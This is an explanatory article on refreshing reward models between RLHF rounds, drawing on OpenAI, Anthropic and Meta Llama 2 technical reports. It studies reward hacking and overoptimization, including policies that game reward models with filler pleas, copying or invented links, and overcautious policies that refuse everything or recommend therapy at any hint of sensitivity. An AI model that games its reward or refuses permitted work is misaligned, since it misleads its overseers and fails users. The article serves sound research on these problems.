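# Retraining the reward model between rounds of RLHF: what industry technical reports show

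## What is a reward model, and why would it need refreshing?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Pretraining on internet text teaches a model to predict the next word, which is not the same task as answering a question well. Often nobody can write a formula for a good answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a funny reply. But people can still usually pick the better of two replies. RLHF collects many such choices, fits a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic's 2022 paper calls the reward model a preference model. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

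A reward model scores a policy's answers in place of people, whose judgement is slow and expensive to collect. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used at most 60,000 human labels per model, while the policy produced two million answers in training. The reward model scored all of them. As training changes the policy, its answers move away from the ones that people judged, and the scores become less trustworthy. Several developers therefore refresh the reward model by collecting new comparisons on the changed policy's answers and retraining it before they continue. Although the practice is common, it is hard to establish whether it stops a policy from exploiting its reward model.

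### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the RLHF loop in what became its standard form. The paper introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. A team of about 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored the answers.

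A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Training breaks each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36 pairs). For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where r is the reward model's score. Lowering this loss pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the rejected one's. The same function σ converts a gap between two scores into a predicted win rate:

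P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A scores one point higher than answer B. The reward model then predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, because 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73. The loss on that pair is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. A gap of zero corresponds to a prediction of 50%, and a gap of three to 95%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, Anthropic, 2022) also converts score gaps into Elo, the chess rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings determines the expected win rate. One point of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

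Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Adding ten to every score would not change any of its predictions, so a reward of 4 from one reward model cannot be compared with a reward of 4 from another.

The 73% is also only a prediction. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for labellers whose judgements had gone into training, and 69.6% of the time for labellers held out of it. The labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so much of the error reflects real disagreement between people. Still, a reward model's predictions are fairly noisy from the start, even on familiar kinds of answer.

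### How training uses the score

In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reward model scores each answer the policy writes. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how much each update can change it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) repeated this for a million answers per run.

Most PPO set-ups add a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log of a ratio: the probability that the policy gives an answer, divided by the probability that the starting model π₀ gave it. The reward that PPO maximises becomes

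R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) )

and β sets the price of straying. In the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues β was 0.05, and the smaller of their two final policies ended at a KL divergence of 18, so the penalty took about 0.9 points off the average reward. Practice varies a great deal. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it.

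In rejection sampling, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the best one with ordinary supervised learning. Lambert (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Basics*, says developers usually generate 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Selecting the best answer without the fine-tuning is called best-of-n sampling, which changes the answer the user gets but leaves the model unchanged.

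Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as training the language model itself as a reward model. Someone or something must still choose the preferred answer in each pair. No reward model is involved if people do this, but if a developer uses one to label the pairs, its errors reach the policy through the data.

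### Why a fixed reward model wears out

A reward model needs refreshing partly because its training data covers a limited range of answers. Stiennon and colleagues note that theirs learned from a small number of comparisons over a fairly narrow range of summaries. After a policy has trained for a while, it writes answers outside that range, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them.

Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score high because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. Extrapolation errors alone might cancel out, with some answers scoring too high and others too low, but this selection skews the errors on the policy's answers towards scores that are too high. The skew grows as training continues. Bai and colleagues make the general point that reinforcement learning may turn any weakness in the reward model into higher reward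 without making the policy better in the eyes of human evaluators.

Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer. To study it, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one fixed reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, then asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. Light training improved the summaries, but with more training, human preference fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, until people tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics, an overoptimized policy wrote that a "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of other posts repeat much of the same wording, whatever the topic, and many end in "pls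 halp". The team also saw quality decline when they optimized for ROUGE, which is not a learned reward but a fixed formula that counts word overlap with a reference summary. With ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a lower level.

Reward hacking is narrower and means that the policy earns a high score by exploiting a particular flaw in the reward instead of by doing the task better. Xiong and colleagues describe models that repeat pleasing but irrelevant words, and remark that the surest way to maximise a "safety reward" is to refuse every question. Such flaws are sometimes visible before any policy has exploited them. When labellers edited summaries to make them both better and shorter, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues preferred the edit 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people, so length by itself earned some credit. When their smaller reward model compared a good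 summary with a copy that had a pointless "What should I do?" added at the end, it preferred the clean version only 34% of the time. The pleas for help in the overoptimized summaries look like an extreme form of the same weakness, although Stiennon and colleagues do not make that connection.

A KL penalty deals with this by keeping the policy's answers close to the kind that people have judged. Refreshing the reward model instead adds human judgments of the answers the policy now gives. If labellers see a "pls halp" summary beside an ordinary one, they will choose the ordinary one, and a reward model trained on that choice should stop rewarding the trick. The policy may then learn another trick, which is why the reward model may need refreshing again. But repeated refreshes won't fix a flaw that the labellers don't notice or that they share.

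### What a round can renew

A round is one cycle of collecting data and training a new policy. In each round, the developer may sample new answers from the latest policy (on-policy data) to be judged, instead of reusing an old collection, and may retrain the reward model on fresh judgements of those answers.

A developer can update the policy or collect new human preferences without retraining the reward model. For example, a developer might sample answers from this month's policy, score them with last year's reward model and fine-tune on the highest-scoring ones. The reward model has received no new judgements, so it still overrates whatever it overrated last year. Another developer might pay people to compare this month's answers and train the policy directly on those comparisons with DPO. This adds new human information but doesn't refresh a reward model, and the developer may not even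 have one.

Technical reports call all of these "iterative". Xiong and colleagues list "iterative finetuning" as another name for rejection sampling with fine-tuning, and their own iterative DPO can use preferences from people or from a fixed external model. Only retraining the reward model counts as refreshing it, and readers can't tell from the number of rounds whether that happened.

### Precedents, 2019 to 2022

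The earliest of the OpenAI papers went furthest in retraining the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, with labellers picking the best of four outputs. They worried that a reward model fitted to the original model's text would later have to score very different text. So in their online setting, they trained the reward model once before PPO began and 19 more times while it ran, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far. The new labels were for the current policy's output, with three quarters of them scheduled for the first half of training.

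They also ran an offline version, in which all the labels came from the original model's output and the reward model never changed. This is close to a control run that differs only in freezing the reward model. The two versions did about equally well on the style tasks (50% to 50% for positive sentiment, 48% to 52% for vivid description). On summarisation, with 60,000 labels each, labellers preferred the online model for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles according to the results table, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.

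That is evidence for refreshing the reward model, but it is weak. Repeating a run with human labellers cost too much to do often, and the authors warn that results varied considerably from run to run. In the same table, the Reddit model with 60,000 labels loses to the one with 30,000 by 40% to 60%, presumably from noise, and the online model's 64% win is not much larger.

The summarisation models, which learned to copy, also show the limits of retraining the reward model. The online policy lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, and labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries by 96% to 4% and 84% to 16%. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign that the labellers were rewarding something other than the quality the researchers had in mind, perhaps because copied summaries are quick to check for accuracy. Retraining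 nineteen times on the same labellers' choices could hardly correct that. Collecting labels while training ran made matters worse, because a careless worker's answers might already be in the reward model by the time anyone caught the problem, and a bug in any one part of the system stopped everything. The researchers proposed working in batches from then on: labelling a batch, training the reward model, training the policy with the reward model fixed, then sampling from the new policy and starting over.

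Stiennon and colleagues did roughly that. They sent large batches to labellers and retrained on everything collected so far, producing four generations of reward model. By the label counts in their appendix, the first generation was trained on about 10,800 comparisons and the fourth on about 64,700. About 17,600 of the fourth generation's comparisons were new, and around 12,100 of those included a summary from a policy trained with PPO against the third, which makes this a refresh in the full sense. Those policies had reached KL divergences between 4 and 19, and the final policy of the same size stopped at 18, so the last reward model's training data included summaries from policies that had moved about as far as the final one.

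The paper cannot show how much the fresh comparisons contributed, because later generations also had better training settings and cleaner data. The authors also say they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and chose what seemed best at the time.

In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the reward model and policy steps "can be iterated continuously", with new comparisons collected on the current best policy and used to train a new reward model and then a new policy. In practice, most of their comparisons came from supervised policies, which had not yet been trained against any reward model, and only some came from PPO policies. They cited the KL penalty as protection against overoptimization. Later in 2022, Bai and colleagues made retraining a roughly weekly routine.

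## What did Anthropic's 2022 experiment with weekly retraining find?

For about five weeks, Anthropic collected human comparisons of its newest policies' answers and used them to retrain its reward models and policies roughly once a week. Bai and colleagues described the work in April 2022, and Meta adopted a weekly cadence for Llama 2 the next year. Crowdworkers preferred a policy built partly on the newer comparisons to one built on the same number of older ones, which is the paper's main evidence for retraining. However, at the end of the five weeks, the retrained reward model still predicted bigger improvements than crowdworkers saw in the policy trained against it.

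### Two reward models that stop agreeing

The paper's case for retraining starts with a test of how long a policy can train against a fixed reward model before the scores become untrustworthy. The direct method is to have people compare copies of the policy saved during training, but that is slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues instead took the roughly 140,000 comparisons they had gathered without RLHF policies, split them in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and had both score its answers. The other reward model served as a held-out test because the policy had never trained against it and so could not have learned its quirks.

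For a while, the policy's scores rose together on the reward model used in training and on a second reward model trained on the same kind of data. After about 150,000 training samples the scores diverged, and the reward model used in training scored the policy higher on average than the second model did.

The figure of 150,000 is specific to this set-up, and other settings could raise or lower it. The researchers capped answers at 32 tokens (about 25 words) in these runs, against 128 elsewhere in the paper. They trained seven policies, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust. Small policies trained against equally small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

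Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents this experiment as an example of overoptimization, which the same chapter distinguishes from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, while an overoptimized policy does well on a measure that was flawed from the start. By that distinction, the split-data test is closer to a test for overfitting. Both reward models learned to predict the choices of the same crowdworkers and differed only in which half of the data they saw. If those workers tended to pick longer answers, both models would have learned to reward length, and a policy that padded its answers would have scored well on both. Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may share such failures, so the policy could actually begin exploiting the reward model well before 150,000 samples.

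The test also does not show that new comparisons must come from the latest policy. More data of the old kind would probably have kept the two scores close for longer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in simulation that policies did better and overoptimized less when the reward model was trained on more comparisons from the same source.

The argument for judging the latest policy's answers comes from a different measurement. For pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, the Anthropic team checked how often the reward model picked the same answer as the crowdworker. Accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons. Telling two good answers apart is harder than telling a good one from a bad one. The training data contained few very good answers. And two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores, so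 the reward model's accuracy is close to chance. With a gap of half a point, even a perfectly calibrated model would be right only 62% of the time.

New comparisons of good answers can make up the shortage of data, but they can't do much about the other two. The narrow gaps would lower accuracy even for a faultless reward model, so the falling curve exaggerates the reward model's flaws. Still, a policy trained to maximise the score will produce mostly high-scoring answers, for which the reward model had the least training data. Bai and colleagues blamed this shortage for both the poor calibration at high scores and the divergence between the two reward models. They hypothesised that RLHF policies could supply the missing answers.

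### The weekly loop

The team trained the best policy it could and put it into a chat interface, where crowdworkers asked it for help with any text-based task. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the better one. A conversation yielded about four comparisons, and the team discarded those in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. It then added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, trained new policies against those reward models, and put the policies into the interface.

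This was the last of three phases of data collection. In all of them, most of the answers came from models with 52 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model, with a reward model picking the best of several answers, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
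| Online | A succession of RLHF policies, updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | None |

The starting model was a language model fine-tuned to behave as if every conversation began with a set of sample dialogues showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The reward model used for rejection sampling was trained on the base set, so in the second phase people were already judging answers that a reward model had selected. The online phase was the smallest of the three, with 22,000 comparisons, less than a fifth of all the helpfulness data. Spread evenly over five weeks, that is about 4,400 comparisons a week, from some 1,100 conversations.

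Bai and colleagues retrained both the policy and the reward model from scratch each week. They point out that this differs from the usual meaning of "online", in which a single model keeps learning. A trick that one week's policy had learned could therefore reappear only if the new reward model still rewarded it, but each round also discarded the previous policy's training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) credit the Anthropic paper with the first use of iterated RLHF, although Stiennon and colleagues had already used four generations of reward model. Wolf and colleagues also report that in simulation, four such rounds reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

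Gao and colleagues cited the paper later in 2022 when they recommended periodic retraining, and they worked out what it ought to gain. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. In their simulations a large reward model stood in for human judgement, and its score, the gold reward, followed this curve as PPO training went on:

gold reward = d · (α − β · log d)

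Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. Suppose that k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, cover equal shares of the distance d. Adding up the rounds gives

gold reward = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

so retraining adds β · d · log k. Going from one round to two gains as much as going from two to four, and each further round adds less than the one before. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues left the testing of both assumptions to future work. The second one doesn't fit Anthropic's procedure, in which every policy went back to the same starting point instead of continuing from the last one.

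### Several policies at once, and no red-teaming

RLHF lowers a policy's entropy, which means the policy gives a narrower range of answers. If the team had shown crowdworkers only the latest policy, many pairs would have consisted of two similar answers, from which a reward model learns little. So the team deployed several policies at once, taken from different weeks and different points in training. A worker might then compare this week's policy with last week's, or an early snapshot with a late one. The researchers could also track progress this way, because each choice between two policies counts as a win for one of them. The comparisons made to rank models were also added to the training data.

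The online set contains no red-teaming data. In red-teaming conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of two. Reward models that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness therefore got new information only about helpfulness from the online phase.

The team saw overoptimization most plainly in harmlessness. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top end of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside it. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped much, because workers picked the worse answer and the conversation continued from there, so the data showed what to avoid but never what a sophisticated reply to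 a harmful request looks like.

Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RLHF, which changed the policy's training prompts but not the reward model. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Anthropic researchers replaced human labels for harmlessness with an AI model's judgements. The weekly loop was therefore tried only on helpfulness, where the team thought its earlier policies had probably been trained too little rather than too much.

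### An experiment with equal amounts of data

The comparison at the front of the paper is between the online policies and policies trained on the base and rejection-sampling data alone. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies, but these had advantages besides the online data. They were built with about 20% more data, and their reward model could process 2,048 tokens of conversation instead of 1,024. PPO trained on each sample four times instead of once, which the team had found made training more stable, and the online runs halved the learning rate every 100,000 samples. Any of these differences could account for part of the preference.

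To rule out differences in the amount of data and the training settings, Bai and colleagues built two datasets of about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One was the base set, and the other took about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They trained one reward model on each dataset and one 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, with identical settings. Crowdworkers then compared snapshots of the two policies from throughout training. They clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the mixture, which leaves the source of the data as the explanation.

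This is good evidence that 30,000 comparisons of better answers are more useful than 30,000 further comparisons of the starting model's answers. It is much weaker evidence for retraining weekly, because each side of the experiment trained one reward model, once. The mixture does contain output from the five-week loop, since the online answers came from policies trained with successive reward models. But the experiment didn't test training a single RLHF policy on the base data and then collecting 15,000 comparisons of its answers in one batch, which might have worked just as well.

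The experiment can't separate the effect of online data from that of rejection sampling either. Half of the newer comparisons in the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning and only one reward model. A third run, on base and rejection-sampling data alone, would have shown whether the online comparisons added anything. The paper offers only hints. In a rough comparison in its appendix, the online policies did about as well as, or better than, picking the best of 64 answers from the starting model, but the rejection-sampling models came from an earlier stage with other data and settings. The researchers write that they are optimistic that online training will beat rejection sampling in the long run.

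"The source of the data" also covers more than which model wrote the answers. According to a footnote, each run took its training prompts from its own comparison data, with model-generated prompts added. The policy trained on the mixture therefore had prompts from later conversations with better models, which were probably closer to the conversations in which crowdworkers then judged it. Some of its advantage may come from those prompts and not from a better reward model. During the online phase, the team also let some workers edit an answer, and stored the edited version as the winner over the original. Those comparisons contain some human writing, but by the paper's estimate this affected less than 10% of the online data, so it can explain little of the advantage. The experiment also had only one training run on each side, so chance differences between runs may account for part of the result.

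A more important limit for judging whether refreshing the reward model stops a policy from exploiting it is that the experiment measured only which policy people preferred. A reward model can lead to a better policy and still badly overrate it. Testing whether the mixed-data reward model was harder to exploit would have required comparing each reward model's predictions with the crowdworkers' verdicts on the policy trained against it.

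### Accuracy after retraining

The paper gives some evidence on the quality of the retrained reward models, but only for the final one. Trained on all three datasets, it picked the crowdworkers' preferred answer 74% of the time on held-out base comparisons, 70% on rejection-sampling comparisons and 67% on online comparisons.

Bai and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. That is plausible, and it means the reward model was still least reliable on the answers most like those of the policy it would be training. The paper's three figures don't show how much retraining helped, because the paper doesn't report how a reward model trained without online data scored on the same online test set. A score of 60% would mean the fresh comparisons helped a lot, while 66% would mean they hardly helped.

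The researchers also present as encouraging a plot of the final reward model's scores for answers from each source. The online answers score highest, then the rejection-sampling answers, then the base ones. This is weak evidence of quality. Rejection sampling picks the answers that an earlier reward model scored highly, and RLHF trains a policy to produce such answers. A later reward model trained on much of the same data is likely to score them highly too, whether or not they are better. The plot does show that the loop produced the comparisons the hypothesis called for, in the range of scores where the older data was sparse.

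### Where the predicted gains went

For the final online policies, the team had crowdworkers compare snapshots saved during training, the slow, expensive test that the split-data experiment had replaced. The researchers then compared the resulting Elo scores with the reward model's predictions. The policies had improved a good deal, but the predicted scores were much too high.

An appendix tries to work out why, by calculating the Elo score of each snapshot in four ways:

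- from the reward model's average score on held-out prompts, recorded during training (the prediction that came out too high);
- from the reward model's average score on the conversations that crowdworkers actually had with the snapshots;
- from the reward model's choices in those conversations, counting the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner;
- from the crowdworkers' own choices.

Each step down the list changes one thing, so the drop at each step shows how much that thing contributes to the overestimate.

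The largest effect the researchers cite is that the conversations differed between the first two measurements. On the held-out prompts, a snapshot wrote only the final reply in a dialogue that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworker tests the snapshots wrote every reply. The reward model's scores were considerably lower on these real conversations, which explains a significant part of the gap.

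The researchers tried counting only which answer the reward model scored higher, ignoring the size of the gap, but this barely changed the overestimate. They did this because reward scores might not add up along a chain of policies. Suppose that policy A scores two points above B, and B two points above C. The reward model then predicts that people will prefer A to B 88% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, and both predictions may be right. But it also predicts that people will prefer A to C 98% of the time, which may well be too high.

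The remaining difference is between the reward model's choices and the crowdworkers' choices on the same pairs of answers. It is the closest the paper comes to a direct measure of exploitation, because only the judge changes. The researchers attribute a significant proportion of the whole discrepancy, but not all of it, to the change of conversations, and they list failures of the reward model among the causes. So even after the weekly retraining, the reward model appears to have favoured the later snapshots more than people did.

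The change of conversations affects users as well as the measurement. The policy was trained to raise its score on one kind of prompt, and much of the gain did not appear when people talked to it, so the reward overstated the improvement for users. New judgements of answers don't fix this by themselves, but new prompts might, and the retraining loop supplied some of those too.

Part of the overestimate may also be built into the procedure. The last policy trains against a reward model that has learned from judgements of earlier policies but not of the last one, so any new weakness the last policy finds in it goes uncorrected. Weekly retraining could still make the overestimate smaller, but to find out whether it did, the team would have needed to run the same rounds with a frozen reward model.

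Anthropic hired professional writers to compose good assistant replies, then asked crowdworkers to compare them with typical replies from two final online policies. Crowdworkers chose the policy's reply over the writer's 56% of the time when the policy was trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and 51% of the time when it was trained only for helpfulness. The final reward model typically scored the policies' replies higher than the writers'. Bai and colleagues suggest that this may be largely because the policies had overfitted to the reward model.

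### Whose preferences the reward model learned

All of these results depend on the crowdworkers, who both supplied the training data and judged the models. The group changed during the project, and the researchers think its work probably got better, which they say makes the online programme harder to judge. This affects the equal-sized experiment too, because the online comparisons came last. If the later workers chose more carefully, a mixture with later data would produce a better reward model even if the newer answers were no more informative than the old ones. The bias could also run the other way, since workers who had done the task many times may have drifted towards unusual conversations.

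Early on, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, and later a group of around 30 received the high-priority tasks. A reward model trained on their recent choices may partly learn what those particular people like, and crowdworkers from the same pool then judged the policies.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, where random choice would give 50%. In OpenAI's summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that their labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time across the reward model's training data. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers who supplied no training data agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's 63% is low, although the tasks and the people being compared differ. The figure comes from about 320 examples, which the Anthropic team suspects were unrepresentative because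 the reward model did several percentage points worse on them than on the full test set.

How much the 63% matters depends on what caused the disagreement. Random mistakes can average out over tens of thousands of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues raised their labellers' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% by taking the majority choice of three labellers. Averaging may have helped in Anthropic's experiment too, since the largest reward model, which learned from many workers, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did.

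Disagreement that always goes in the same direction does not average out. In the paper, for example, crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, although their instructions said that lying isn't helpful and, in the detailed version, warned them to treat any link with great suspicion. A policy that invents links would win such comparisons, and a reward model retrained on them every week would keep rewarding invented links.

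Frequent retraining also made it harder to check the workers. The team tried having them rate one another's conversations, but found that agreement between raters was a poor guide to quality. Workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores, and the answers they compared kept changing as new policies were introduced. The researchers instead relied on spot checks of how well the workers wrote.

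## How did Llama 2 combine fourteen weekly data batches with five RLHF versions?

Meta gathered human comparisons in fourteen weekly batches while it developed Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of its Llama 2 language model. As the data came in, the team retrained its reward models and trained five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe this process in *LLAMA 2*, but do not state which batches went into which version or how many times they retrained the reward models. If the batches were spread evenly, there would be about three per version.

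Llama 2's loop was far larger than Anthropic's, whose online phase had produced 22,000 comparisons. Meta's team suspected that the repeated updates helped keep its reward scores in line with human preferences, but published little evidence to test this.

### The weekly batches

Meta began by fine-tuning the pretrained model on 27,540 example answers. Thomas Scialom, one of the project's leaders, told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that he had originally wanted to buy another 100,000 written answers and only a few comparisons. After a few weeks, the model was usually writing better answers than the annotators, so the team moved its effort to comparisons.

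For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two answers. The answers came from two different variants of the model, sampled at varying temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are) to make them less alike. The annotator also rated how much better the chosen answer was: significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure.

Annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke a harmful reply and picked the safer of two replies, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers had picked the more harmful one. In 47% of Meta's safety pairs, both replies were safe, so the data included comparisons between acceptable replies to difficult requests, which Anthropic's team had lacked.

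| Batch | New comparisons | Running total | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 547 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 22,633 | 555 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 52,779 | 603 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 653 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 | 604 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 196,106 | 655 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 662 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 375,729 | 670 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 502,964 | 675 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 724 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 776,561 | 812 |
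| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 817 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 1,168,735 | 906 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 1,008 |

The batches grew because Meta hired more annotators and the existing ones got faster. The last four batches supplied more than half of all the comparisons. This growth kept each new batch at 17% or more of all the comparisons collected up to that point.

Touvron and colleagues explain that they collected data this way because the policy's answers change as it improves, and reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without exposure to the new answers. They therefore consider it important to gather comparisons of the latest policy's answers before each new round of tuning. They cite an earlier paper by Scialom in support, but report no measurement of such a decline in Llama 2's own reward models.

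Developers also had practical reasons to work in rounds. In a 2024 post in his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert points out that annotation companies deliver data in batches, and that small training runs let a developer check progress before committing to a big one. He thinks these reasons probably explain most of the multi-round training at the large labs, so a weekly schedule is not evidence that a reward model becomes outdated within a week.

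### Two reward models with different jobs

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model can perform poorly when the two goals conflict. Each began as a copy of a chat model checkpoint, since a reward model without the policy's knowledge might reward made-up facts.

The team also added a margin, m, to the usual loss on a pair:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

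The margin, m, depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the winning answer. In the larger of the two settings Meta tried, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near tie. If an annotator found an answer significantly better and the reward model scored it one point higher than the other, the loss would be 0.31 without the margin and 2.13 with it. The gap would have to widen to four points for the loss with the margin to fall to 0.31. The reward model therefore learns to score answers further apart when annotators strongly prefer one.

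The larger margin helped only slightly, raising the helpfulness model's accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% and its overall accuracy from 62.5% to 62.9%. It also pushed scores towards the extremes. Touvron and colleagues warn that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards, and suggest more work on calibration. With a margin, a score gap also no longer converts into a predicted win rate by the standard formula.

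Meta first trained its reward models on public datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and OpenAI's summarisation data, while it collected enough comparisons of its own. It kept some of the public data in the final mixture after finding that it did no harm. Touvron and colleagues thought the variety might help the reward models generalise and prevent reward hacking, which would make it a second possible defence alongside the weekly updates.

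### More data, but more near ties

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. On these, the final reward models did much better when the annotator had expressed a strong preference.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model, helpfulness test set | Safety model, safety test set |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
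| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On near ties, both models did only slightly better than chance. This is partly unavoidable, because annotators also agree less when two answers are similar. Meta asked GPT-4 to choose between the same answers without any special training, and it was right on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs.

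The team trained reward models of several sizes on the growing collection, adding the batches in order, to measure how much the additional data helped. Accuracy generally rose with both data and model size, and it was still rising after the last batch. A year later, Scialom told Latent Space that he had no better idea of how much data was enough, only that improvement was "not plateauing yet".

Over the same weeks, the share of near ties rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better policies, which often gave annotators two equally good answers to choose between. The changing mix of ratings makes accuracy hard to compare across batches. For example, a reward model that is right on 80.7% of clear preferences and 54.7% of near ties would have an accuracy of 67.7% on a batch split evenly between the two, but 59.9% on a batch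 with four fifths near ties.

The later batches differed in other ways too. Meta asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to more complex ones, and it deliberately collected more multi-turn conversations. Lower accuracy on a late batch could come from either of these changes or from a shift in the policy's style.

The rising curve therefore shows that more comparisons improved the reward model, but not that old reward models failed on new policies. Meta could have tested this with the data it had by training one reward model on the first five batches and another on all six, then comparing their accuracy on held-out pairs from the sixth. Training both models on the same amount of data would have separated the effect of fresh answers from the effect of extra ones, as Anthropic's equal-sized datasets did. Touvron and colleagues report accuracy only on the pooled test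 sets.

The Llama 2 paper argues that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy. That is reasonable early on, when many answers are plainly bad. But once most pairs are near ties, the reward model is barely better than chance on a growing share of them.

### From rejection sampling to PPO

Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling, selecting answers with the best reward model available at the time. Only the 70-billion-parameter policy generated answers, and Meta trained the smaller models on them.

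After V4, the team ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampling checkpoint for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers, and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Most of the versions were therefore trained without PPO's continual adjustment to the reward model's scores. In rejection sampling, the policy generates all the answers before the update begins, so it can't adapt to the reward model during the update. Touvron and colleagues note that repeating the process narrows this difference, since each version samples afresh from the one before.

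PPO needed a single score for each answer, which Meta obtained by switching between its two reward models:

R_c = R_safety, if the prompt carries a safety tag or R_safety < 0.15

R_c = R_helpfulness, otherwise

The tags marked prompts in Meta's dataset that might draw an unsafe answer. On all other prompts, the helpfulness model set the reward unless the safety model scored the answer below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers.

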